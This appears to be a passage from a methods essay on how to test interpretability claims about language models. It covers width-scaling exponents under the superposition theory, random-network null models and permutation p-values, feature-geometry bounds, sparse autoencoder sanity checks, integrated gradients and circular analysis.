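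Liu and colleagues made a second estimate from the Chinchilla models, which Hoffmann and colleagues had trained to find the best balance between model size and training data. A replication of that study found that the loss falls with the number of parameters N as 1/N^0.35, with an error of 0.02 on the exponent. In those models N grows with the width m as m^2.52, so the exponent for width is 2.52 × 0.35 = 0.88, with a reported error of 0.06.

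### How far 0.91 is from 1

How far the estimate is from 1, relative to its uncertainty, depends on what "±" means, which the paper never defines for the language-model fit. Captions for some of the toy-model figures identify the error bars as standard errors. If 0.04 is also a standard error, the estimate is 2.25 standard errors below 1. A gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur about once in forty measurements if the true exponent were 1.

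The Chinchilla estimate is below 1 by 2.0 times its error of 0.06. That error comes from adding the relative errors of the two numbers in the product. Combining them as independent errors gives 0.05, which puts the estimate 2.3 errors below 1. If the errors on both estimates are independent standard errors, the two estimates combine to 0.90 ± 0.03, which is three errors below 1. The estimates therefore fit the prediction rather poorly if it is read strictly, as a claim that the exponent is exactly 1.

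The derivation is approximate, so the prediction need not be read that strictly, but the report of a match should then state how large the approximation error is. One correction comes from the lower bound on overlap, which is not exactly 1/m at width m. For a finite vocabulary of F tokens, the slope of the bound corresponds to an exponent of 1 + m/(F − m). With 51,200 tokens, this is 1.01 at width 512 and 1.09 at width 4,096. The correction moves the prediction upwards, away from the measured values.

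Liu and colleagues call both estimates "close to 1" without stating a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 would include the open models' estimate of 0.91 but exclude Chinchilla's 0.88. The tolerance would have to be 0.17 for the open models and 0.24 for Chinchilla to include all values within two errors of each estimate.

A follow-up study shows that, without a stated tolerance, a value far from the prediction can be described as agreeing with it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a related toy model with random, fixed feature directions. The final loss fell with width with an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01. They wrote that this "aligns closely" with the earlier width law, which predicts an exponent of 1, although the difference is 30 times their stated error. The models differ, so the result need not contradict the earlier theory. But it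 can hardly confirm that theory unless an exponent of 0.7, which is equally far from 1, would also have confirmed it.

A sensible tolerance depends on which rival explanation a researcher wants to exclude. For token frequencies with α = 1, weak superposition predicts that the loss falls only with the logarithm of the width, so the same fit would give an exponent near 0. Even a tolerance of 0.3 separates that from 1, so the language-model result is good evidence against weak superposition of tokens. Excluding a rival that predicts 0.8 would require a much smaller tolerance and a smaller error, and no tolerance could exclude a rival that also predicts 1.

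A validation claim about an exponent should therefore state the derivation and its assumptions, every quantity the fit could adjust, what the error includes, and the tolerance with the reason for it. Here, the derivation and the adjustable quantities are reported, but the error is given as a number without an explanation of what it includes, and no tolerance is given.

### Other routes to the same exponent

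Liu and colleagues name two other arguments that lead to 1/m, both of which rely on averaging. If m parts of a network estimate the same quantity with independent errors of variance σ², their average has a mean squared error of σ²/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This reasoning doesn't involve features or overlaps. The resource model, published in 2024 by a group that included two of the same researchers, applies it to parameters that all perform the same task with some noise. The second argument, variance-limited scaling, concerns networks that become very large while the training data stay fixed, where the central limit theorem again gives 1/m.

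They set both arguments aside because they think neither fits language models. The resource model mainly concerns networks with more parameters than their task requires, and variance-limited scaling concerns networks that are large relative to their data. They argue that language models are in the opposite situation, with far more features to represent than dimensions to put them in. This is a reasonable ground for preferring superposition, but it is separate from the measured exponent, which would be the same under either account.

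Weak superposition could also produce the measured exponent. It predicts an exponent of α − 1, which equals 1 when α is 2. The measured token frequencies rule this out only if tokens are the features. If the features that limit a language model are instead concepts whose frequencies fall more steeply, with α = 1.91, weak superposition gives exactly 0.91. Ruling it out therefore depends on the assumption that each token is one feature, which is the one assumption with no evidence behind it.

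Depth is another possible explanation, because wider language models usually have more layers. If depth and width grow in proportion, a loss that falls as 1/depth also falls as 1/m. Liu and colleagues recognised this problem and argued that when designers choose depth and width well, the losses from each should be similar and fall at similar rates. Their fit included only width, so it could not test this.

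### Separating width from depth

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, February 2026), by the same three researchers and a new colleague, attributes the effect of depth to ensemble averaging, in which many layers make similar contributions and their errors partly cancel. Each of ℓ layers contributes an error of size 1/ℓ. If these errors are independent, they add up to about 1/√ℓ. The loss near its minimum grows with the square of the total error, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ.

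Their evidence includes the way activations change from layer to layer. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers rotated the activations by similar small angles for 99.6 per cent of tokens. Across models of different depths, the average angle shrank roughly in proportion to 1/ℓ. Successive changes were only weakly correlated, which is evidence against the rival idea that the layers trace out a smooth path in small steps. In a toy model, the smooth-path mechanism gave an exponent of about 1 early in training, the same as averaging, but near 3 once training had converged. The researchers prefer averaging because they are concerned with converged models, but they say they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms with the same signature.

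The 2025 paper set aside this same central-limit argument for width, citing the same two works. Averaging across layers does not imply averaging across dimensions, but anyone who accepts the argument for depth needs a specific reason to rule it out for width.

To separate the two, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues fitted 203 Chinchilla losses with separate power laws for width, depth and the amount of training data. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 and the depth exponent 1.2 ± 0.3. The ± values are standard errors, which they calculated from how sensitive the fit is to each parameter, assuming the noise is the same for every model. The width exponent in this fit is a quarter of a standard error below 1.

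The new fit may explain why the earlier Chinchilla estimate was low. In these models, depth ℓ grows roughly as m^0.67, so a loss that falls as 1/ℓ appears to fall as 1/m^0.67 when plotted against width m. If width contributes two thirds of the size-dependent loss and depth one third, the apparent exponent is (2 × 1 + 0.67)/3 = 0.89, very near the inferred 0.88. If so, about a third of the loss that seemed to come from superposition would come from depth instead. This explanation was proposed after the estimate was known, and a later fit complicates it.

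In *Neural Scaling Universality* (June 2026), Liu and Gore argued that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models at 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for training time. Most of their fits hold the exponents at those values and adjust only the coefficients. Such fits can show that the formula describes the losses well but cannot measure the exponents. When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary in a fit to Chinchilla data, they got a width exponent of 0.87 ± 0.06, which they called "broadly consistent" with 1.

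| Data and method | Width exponent | Meaning of the error | Errors from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: four open families, width only | 0.91 ± 0.04 | Not defined | 2.25 |
| Liu and colleagues: Chinchilla, inferred from parameter count | 0.88 ± 0.06 | Combined from two fits | 2.0 |
| Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues: Chinchilla, depth separate | 0.98 ± 0.08 | Standard error | 0.25 |
| Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues: the same, resampled | 1.00 ± 0.04 | Spread over 200 resamples | 0 |
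| Liu and Gore: Chinchilla, depth separate | 0.87 ± 0.06 | Not defined for this fit | 2.2 |

The width exponents 0.98 and 0.87 come from the same experiments and the same formula. The analyses differ mainly in which models they exclude. The February paper excluded the 40 models with the highest losses, and the June paper excluded the 10 with the least training data. Both explained that insufficiently trained models do not yet follow the power law, and both chose the cutoff by looking at the size of the errors. The choice changed the width exponent by 0.11, more than either stated error. It also changed the exponent for training data from 0.30 to 0.34, although each paper gives an error of 0.01. The stated errors do not include the effect of choosing which models to exclude, and a realistic error on the width exponent would be at least 0.1.

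Refitting to random resamples of the 203 data points gave a depth exponent of 1.01 with a spread of 0.02, whereas the original fit gave 1.2 with an error of 0.3. These two estimates of the same uncertainty should not differ fifteenfold, and the smaller one is hard to rely on without an explanation for the difference.

More data of the usual kind may not help separate the contributions of width and depth. Liu and Gore also analysed the Farseer models, whose designers had increased width and depth in exact proportion, so no fit can separate the two. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained small language models in 152 combinations of depth and width, but at fixed parameter budgets, where a wider model must have fewer layers. They caution that the exponents from their fit do not identify separate losses from representation and processing. Their models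 also process text one byte at a time, with a vocabulary of only 256, so at widths of 256 or more the tokens would not need to overlap.

Shi and colleagues conclude in their survey that the measurements by Liu and colleagues support a particular reading of the language-model head but do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network. The later fits make an exponent near 1 for width more believable, but they still don't identify its cause.

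### Why the toy-model tests are stronger

The theory predicted the same value for all the language models because token frequencies had α close to 1 in every vocabulary and dataset. In the toy model, Liu and colleagues could change the prediction by choosing α.

| α | Exponent under weak superposition | Exponent under strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
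| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The experiments trained networks at 17 values of α between 0 and 2 and ten settings of weight decay. Networks trained on the same data had different exponents in the two regimes. This result can't be explained by an averaging argument that always gives 1, or by a theory in which the exponent depends only on the data.

Given the number of represented features, the formula for weak superposition predicts the loss itself as well as the exponent. This is a harder test, and the measured losses were close to the predictions. Under strong superposition, the same formula gives a loss of almost zero, but the networks' losses were well above that. The theory predicts that the formula should fail there, so the failure is useful evidence that the two regimes differ.

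Liu and colleagues also tried frequencies that do not follow a power law. In networks with 10,240 features and strong superposition, the exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fall exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for frequencies that fall linearly. Under weak superposition, only the power-law frequencies produced a power-law loss, as the derivation implies.

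These tests also have weaknesses. For some curves, the researchers fitted only the part that looked straight on a logarithmic plot, which made a power law easier to find. They compared the exponent α − 1 with only the nine cases closest to no superposition. The rule max(1, 2(α − 1)) came from the same networks that appear to confirm it, so it needs to be tested on new data. The networks with widths from 50 to 150 already depart from it.

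*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) presents a newer theory of the same kind of toy model, in which the loss falls as 1/m only above a critical width. Below that width, some features have no appreciable representation, and the loss depends only weakly on width. Above it, the theory predicts that the loss grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, whereas Liu and colleagues found it roughly proportional to that number. Their control of the row lengths may explain the difference. Measuring this relationship in a toy model would provide a check separate from the width exponent.

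### A measurement that would discriminate

For language models, Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature statistics change. Under the toy-model rule, the most informative change would be to a value of α where the explanations predict different exponents. At α = 1, strong superposition and averaging both predict an exponent of 1. At α = 1.75, strong superposition predicts 1.5, averaging still predicts 1, and weak superposition predicts 0.75.

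A researcher could therefore train language models on artificial text whose token frequencies follow a power law with α = 1.75. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 and widths of 64, 96, 128, 192 and 256, m²/2 would stay below the vocabulary size, where the rule for steep frequencies held best. The widths would also have to exceed the critical width. Keeping the number of layers and the amount of training data fixed would put their contributions into the constant, as long as they do not interact much with width. A tolerance of 0.1 around each of the three predictions keeps their ranges separate, and an error of 0.04 in the measured exponent, including the effect of leaving out different models, would be small enough to choose between them.

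An exponent of 1 in this experiment would count against strong superposition, but it could also mean that tokens are not the features that limit the loss. Examining the rows of the language-model head would help distinguish these explanations. In the toy model with steep frequencies, the rare features crowd together, and their overlaps hardly shrink as the width grows. If the rows for rare tokens did the same and the exponent were still 1, the packing would match the theory, but something else would determine how the loss scales with width.

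## Comparing the number with random and untrained networks

Besides comparing a matching number with rival theories, a researcher can run exactly the same analysis on a system that lacks the proposed mechanism, called a *null model*, and compare the results. Null models are often easy to make for neural networks, because anyone can fill a network with random weights. If the null model also gives the predicted value, the match is weak evidence for the mechanism.

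### Random directions also overlap by 1/m

In the 51,200-item vocabulary example, the packing theory predicted a mean squared overlap of 1/m, or 0.00195, and the researcher measured 0.0020. The obvious null model is the same number of directions drawn at random instead of learned.

In m dimensions, the squared overlap of two random directions of length 1 has an expected value of 1/m. If we rotate the space so that the first direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of the second direction. Because the second direction has length 1, the squares of its m coordinates add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square has the same expected value, 1/m.

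Random directions therefore match the packing theory's prediction at every width. Chance variation is negligible because the average covers 1.3 billion pairs. The tightest possible packing gives 0.00193, only 1 per cent less than random directions. If the researcher's figure is accurate to its last digit, it fits random directions slightly better than the tightest packing, whose value would round to 0.0019.

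To show that training had improved on chance, a researcher would have to measure the overlap to within a small fraction of 1 per cent and find a value below 0.00195. The test is easier with fewer features, because random directions are then further from the minimum. With twice as many features as dimensions, their mean squared overlap is almost twice the minimum possible.

Liu and colleagues found that overlaps in real language models roughly followed 1/m, but random directions would have done the same, so the measured overlaps do not support a claim that training packs features well. This matters less for their own argument. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the argument's geometric premise is only that the directions spread about evenly through the space, and interference would fall as 1/m whether training or chance had spread them.

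### A p-value from null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

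The test needs a statistic, a number that is larger the better an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe. The researcher computes it for the trained network and then repeats the whole analysis, including any fitting, on B null models. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If three of B = 99 null models do at least as well as the trained network, then p = (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04. If none does, p = 0.01, the smallest value that 99 null models can give. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network. If the trained network were another random network, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so a p-value of 0.04 or less would occur 4 per cent of the time.

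Testing a validation claim requires a different statistic, because a large value doesn't support a theory that predicted a small one. The natural choice is closeness to the prediction, such as the negative of the distance between the predicted and measured values. In the vocabulary example, all 99 random vocabularies give 0.0020 to two significant figures, so all of them come at least as close to the prediction as the trained model does, and p = (1 + 99)/100 = 1.

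The formula is valid for any number of null models, B, and 20 are enough to get a p-value below 0.05. Testing several metrics requires more. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of metrics. For ten metrics, the threshold becomes 0.005, which requires at least 199 null models.

### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to make a null model. Each removes something different from the network, so the choice determines what a researcher can learn from the comparison.

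| Null model | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Full weight randomisation: the same architecture with new random weights | Whether the result requires any training |
| Partial reinitialisation: new random weights in some layers only | Whether the result depends on what those layers learned |
| Rotated representations: a random rotation of the activations | Whether the result depends on particular axes, such as single neurons |
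| Early checkpoints: the same network saved partway through training | Whether the result appears before the behaviour it is supposed to explain |
| Shuffled labels: the same activations with their labels reassigned at random | Whether the analysis finds a relation to the labels where none exists |

A null model has to change the quantity being tested. Rotating a set of directions preserves every length and angle, so the mean squared overlap stays the same. A researcher who used rotations to test the packing theory would get p = 1 whatever the network had learned.

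Three probing experiments in the same paper show how much the baseline matters. The first trained linear probes on each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. No layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from those copies, although the later layers were starting to score higher.

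In the second experiment, the probes predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, and remains after passing through random layers.

The third experiment tested whether a Pythia model with 160 million parameters represents where places are. The probes predicted latitude and longitude from the activations on place names. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, which separates what those layers add from what the embeddings already contain. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates, and this fell to about 38 per cent after a pass through all the random layers. The trained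 model's last layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations of the null results, but improved only slightly on the embeddings. If the baseline had been a guess of the average location, the information in the embeddings would have looked like a finding about the whole network.

### The floor on cross-talk and the leverage identity

Researchers often aim for the lower bound on overlap, but closeness to it is misleading evidence that a network has arranged its features efficiently. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows why, with a proof that explains what closeness to the bound measures.

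They consider a code, meaning a set of F directions in m dimensions, and give each feature its best possible linear readout. A readout for feature i is a vector gᵢ, scaled so that gᵢ·wᵢ = 1, where wᵢ is the feature's direction. When only feature i is present, the readout returns its strength. When only another feature j is present, with strength 1, the readout should return 0 but returns gᵢ·wⱼ, which is called the *cross-talk*. If the directions have length 1 and each readout is the feature's own direction, the cross-talk is the overlap.

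To find the least possible cross-talk, let S be the m × m matrix w₁w₁ᵀ + … + w_F w_Fᵀ, which records how heavily the features use each part of the space. The *leverage* of feature i is

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ S⁻¹ wᵢ

Leverage is 1 when the other features leave a dimension to feature i alone, and it falls towards 0 as they crowd its direction. The sum of the squared responses of gᵢ to all F features, its own included, is gᵢᵀSgᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

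(gᵢ·wᵢ)² ≤ (gᵢᵀSgᵢ) × hᵢ

The left-hand side is 1, so the sum of squared responses is at least 1/hᵢ, and the best readout attains that value. Taking away the feature's response to itself, which is 1, leaves a total squared cross-talk of 1/hᵢ − 1. The average over all F(F − 1) ordered pairs of features is then

least mean squared cross-talk = (1/h₁ + … + 1/h_F − F) / (F(F − 1))

The leverages always add up to m, because their sum is the trace of S⁻¹S, the m × m identity matrix. When positive numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest if they are all equal. Here each would be m/F, and the reciprocals would add up to F²/m. Substituting this gives the floor:

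(F²/m − F) / (F(F − 1)) = (F − m) / (m(F − 1))

This is the same expression as the bound on the overlaps. A code reaches this lower bound exactly when every feature has the same leverage, and its distance from the bound measures how unevenly the leverage is distributed.

A code can have equal leverage and still be useless, for example if the vocabulary is sorted into 512 groups of identical directions. In a small example with m = 2 and F = 4, features 1 and 3 point along the first axis and features 2 and 4 along the second. The matrix S is then twice the identity, and every leverage is 1/2. Each feature's total squared cross-talk is 1/(1/2) − 1 = 1, so the mean over the 12 ordered pairs is 4/12 = 1/3. This equals the floor, (4 − 2)/(2 × 3) = 1/3, yet no readout can distinguish feature 1 from feature 3, or feature 2 from feature 4.

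Four directions at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, one for each feature, also have a mean of exactly 1/3, so the metric does not distinguish the two codes. The mean is higher for an uneven code. With three features on the first axis and one on the second, the leverages are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, and their mean is 1/2, or 1.5 times the floor.

Random directions come close to the floor for the same reason the doubled axes do. When there are thousands of them, they are spread almost evenly across the space, so every leverage is close to m/F.

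### Released dictionaries and small trained networks

Borobia and colleagues computed the ratio of least cross-talk to the floor for 40 matrices from published work. Twenty-four were sparse autoencoder dictionaries, and 16 were matrices through which the layers of a language model write their results. The matrices had widths from 576 to 4,096 and 4.5 to 85.3 times as many features as dimensions. As controls, they drew random directions with the same m and F.

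| Directions | Ratio to the floor |
|---|---|
| 7 random controls | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |
| Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model, 10 layers | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| 40 released matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |

All 40 released matrices are further from the theoretical optimum than random directions of the same shape, so it is not a success that some come within 1 per cent of it. There was only one random draw for each shape, and a comparison with a single draw can never give a p-value below 1/2. One draw is enough here because, according to the theory, the ratio should hardly vary between draws, and the smallest excess over the optimum among the 40 matrices is 11 times the largest among the controls.

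The excess might have come from the procedure for training autoencoders rather than from the language models. A comparison with random directions cannot rule this out, because those directions are not trained. EleutherAI, a research group, had released two sets of autoencoders that provide a better control. Both were trained with the same recipe on the same data, one set on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on a randomly initialised copy of it. The ratios were at most 1.0065 for the random copy and at least 1.0105 for the trained model, so most of the excess seems to depend on what the model learned. The ten layers all come from a single pair of models, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent tests.

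This control also shows that random directions are too lenient a baseline for a trained dictionary. The autoencoders on the random copy were at least seven times as far from the floor as any random control, although the copy had learned nothing. The lowest of the 40 released ratios, 1.0055, comes from another model but lies within the range for the random copy, so an excess that small need not reflect anything a model has learned.

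The ratio also has technical weaknesses. Changing a direction's length changes its leverage, so Borobia and colleagues scaled all the directions in the 40 matrices to length 1. A dictionary direction that never becomes active still affects the leverage of the others, so two autoencoders that behave identically can have different ratios. The ratio also depends a good deal on the choice of layer. In one model, Qwen3-8B, it was 1.2018 at layer 17 and 1.0178 at the last layer.

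In a second set of experiments, they trained their own small networks, with twice as many features as dimensions, and varied the loss. The L2 loss is the squared error, and the L4 loss raises each error to the fourth power, which penalises large errors much more heavily.

| Width m | L2 loss | L4 loss | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6 | 1.0006 | 1.0187 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 1.0003 | 1.0099 |
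| 200 | 29.9 | 1.0002 | 1.0049 |
| 400 | 32.3 | 1.0001 | 1.0025 |

Under the L2 loss, some features had much shorter directions than others, which makes the leverage very uneven. Researchers disagree about what networks trained under the two losses compute, but the loss clearly has a large effect on the geometry. The L4 results are close to those in the untrained column. The L4 ratio of 1.0006 is 18 times smaller than the L2 network's but only about 2 per cent below the ratio for random directions, and at width 400 the difference from random is about 0.2 per cent.

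A metric that tests recovery separates the trained and untrained codes better. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features can be present at once before a linear rule with a threshold must fail for at least one of them. At width 200, every feature was recoverable with up to eight present in the code trained with the L4 loss, six in the untrained code, and only one in the code trained with the L2 loss. The L4 code's limit fell from 1.42 times that of the untrained code at width 50 to 1.18 times at width 400, so its advantage may not hold at the widths of large language models.

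### Autoencoders that score well on random networks

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by its scores on standard tests, and many take a high score as a sign that it has found features the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of each trained model and of several randomised versions. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest in the same way, and in a third, they used the model's weights from before training.

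Heap and colleagues sampled 100 dictionary elements from each autoencoder. A language model read passages on which an element was active and described what they had in common. It then used the description to judge whether marks on other passages correctly showed where the element was active. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. Two earlier studies that Heap and colleagues cite, one on single-layer transformers and the other on chess-playing transformers, had found that trained networks did clearly better.

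The descriptions of elements from random networks were accurate because those elements were simple. One was active only on the word "tasks" and another only on "small". A random network still gives each word a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can recover the words. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each element's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew from early layers to late ones, and some elements responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the randomised networks, the spread stayed low at every layer. Unlike the description score, this measure separated trained from random networks.

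The opposite experiment keeps the trained network and restricts the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started each dictionary from random directions and did not let any of them move far, requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, these dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

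| Test | Fully trained | Nearly frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from single dictionary elements | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted dictionaries could have learned a good deal about the network even though their directions were "nearly frozen". A direction that must keep an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn by 37 degrees, and so have an overlap of 0.6 with a feature that was at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02.

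Fully freezing the directions gives a cleaner null model than near-freezing them, and it does not lower every score. Prediction from single elements was as good as with full training, at 0.70 for both in one setting, so that test does not depend on learned directions. The editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The share of activation variance that the dictionary reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, compared with 0.79 under near-freezing. Reconstruction and editing therefore depend partly on learned directions, but both can score well above zero without them.

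Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder all reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions and the fourth found 43 per cent. The directions they found were mostly the frequent ones. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of real text, but the result still shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features.

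Null models of this kind take a lot of computing time. Randomising a network and running a probe is quick, but each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders needed about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU. A permutation test with 99 such autoencoders would take about 50 days on one GPU. Korznikov and colleagues ran their main setting three times, and their description scores come from a single run. So few runs can show that two scores are close, but they cannot support a small p-value.

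### Where null models fail

A null model can be too easy to beat. Heap and colleagues included one that kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred. Descriptions of the resulting dictionary elements scored near chance. If this had been the only control, the autoencoders on random networks would have looked as successful as those on trained ones. The control removes every consistent link between words and activations, so beating it shows only that such a link exists, which nobody doubted.

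Full randomisation is also too easy a test for the exponents of language models. An untrained model gives all tokens roughly equal probability, so with 51,200 tokens its loss is about 10.8 at any width, and the fitted exponent would be near 0. If a trained model's exponent differs from this, that shows only that training works. A better null model would still train the network but prevent it from arranging its features. The toy model of Chen and colleagues comes close to this because its feature directions are fixed. Its loss still fell as a power of the width, so such a law does not require training to arrange the directions.

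The opposite problem arises when the null model shares the mechanism. Suppose that text consists of many sparse features, so that the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z lists the features present and the columns of D are their directions. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of the same sparse features along new directions, so the superposition remains. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can increase superposition, since autoencoders could represent the outputs of a small random network more sparsely than its inputs. An autoencoder that finds sparse features in a random network may therefore be finding real features that came from the text.

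The proposed mechanism may still be correct even if the trained model does not beat the null model. In the vocabulary example, random directions are within 1 per cent of the best possible packing, so the trained model's directions may well be efficiently packed, but the researcher no longer has evidence that training was responsible. A validation claim should state which null model the researchers used, how many times they sampled it, and which parts of the proposed mechanism it still contains.

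Beating a good null model rules out only that null model. The trained Pythia model represents locations better than its random counterparts, but this doesn't show whether it uses that information to answer questions about geography. The uneven leverage of the released dictionaries only restates how they differ from random directions, since the identity makes the two equivalent. The cause could be a component that many directions share, many directions clustered around the most frequent features, or elements that are never active.

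A small p-value is evidence against random computation, but it cannot help a researcher choose between two mechanisms that predict the same value, even if she compares against more random networks.

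## How the choice of metric can produce a match

A predicted value and a measured value can also agree because of the metric. The metric's definition may force the agreement, the researcher may have used the same data to choose the analysis and to test it, or the match may disappear under an equally reasonable way of computing the score.

### Sums that cannot come out wrong

An attribution method divides a network's output among its inputs, giving each a share of the credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each input along the way:

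attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Suppose f = x₁x₂, and we want attributions at the point (2, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). At a fraction t of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the point, the inputs are 2t and 3t. The slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂ = 3t, which averages 1.5 over the line, so the attribution to x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁ = 2t, which averages 1, so the attribution to x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. The attributions add up to 6, which is the change in the output.

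Integrated gradients attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. By the chain rule, the output changes along the straight line from the baseline to the input at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's rate of change. Integrating each feature's term gives its attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues state this result for any function that is continuous and smooth almost everywhere, which covers most neural networks, including those with random weights.

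The total also doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Suppose x₂ rises to 3 first, while x₁ stays at 0. The output stays at 0, so x₂ gets an attribution of 0. When x₁ then rises to 2, the slope is 3, so x₁ gets 6. These attributions also add up to 6, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that attributions along every other path are also guaranteed to add up to the total.

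Choosing between the paths takes further principles. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line partly because it gives equal credit to inputs that play the same role. Averaging over all the orders in which the inputs could rise does this too. Both methods give 3 and 3 for x₁x₂, but for the smaller of x₁ and x₂ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives 1 and 0 while averaging gives 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these two results "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 paper's uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of conditions that do single out the method. Such theorems help a user choose a method with the properties she wants, but they don't show how a particular network computes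 its output.

The guaranteed sum is still a useful test of the code. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With 20 steps, each using the slope at its start, the attributions in the example are 2.85 each and add up to 5.7. With 300 steps, they add up to 5.98. A large gap between the computed sum and the guaranteed one means that there are too few steps or that the program has a bug.

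A researcher can detect a guaranteed match by checking whether the metric could have taken any other value, computing it on a few random networks if the algebra is unclear. She can then look for a related quantity whose value could differ from the theory's prediction. In the example, setting either input to zero removes the whole output of 6, so the two ablation effects add up to 12. A theory that the inputs contribute independently predicts a sum of 6, so it fails this test.

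### Choosing and testing with the same data

Neuroscientists long argued about *circular analysis*, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to analyse and to test it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this double dipping and warn that it distorts results whenever the test statistic is not independent of the selection. They applied widely used analyses to pure noise and found spurious effects.

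The MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, uses a simulation to show how this happens. The simulation has four conditions, A to D, and A and B have the same true effect. The analysis first selects the brain region where A exceeds D. Locations where noise raises A are more likely to be selected, so A also appears to exceed B within that region, with p < 0.01. The difference disappears when the region is selected using independent data.

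Splitting data into groups can have the same result. In an example from *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing*, a treatment has no overall effect on a population of neurons, so the researchers divide the neurons by their activity before the treatment. They find that the low group's responses rose after the treatment. Some neurons were in that group only because their first reading was low by chance, and their second reading would have been higher without any treatment.

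The standard remedy is to test the analysis on held-out data, which nobody looked at when choosing it. With neural networks, the researcher has to hold out a separately trained network, because new text can confirm a match that came from selection. Suppose a theory predicts an exponent of 1, and a researcher measures the exponent in each of a model's 24 layers and reports the closest. If the true exponents are unrelated to the theory and scattered evenly between 0 and 2, the closest will on average be only 0.04 from 1. Measuring the same layer again on new text will confirm the value, because that layer really does have an exponent near 1. If she instead picks the layer in one model and measures it in a second, separately trained one, an exponent unrelated to the theory has only a 4 per cent chance of falling within 0.04 of 1.

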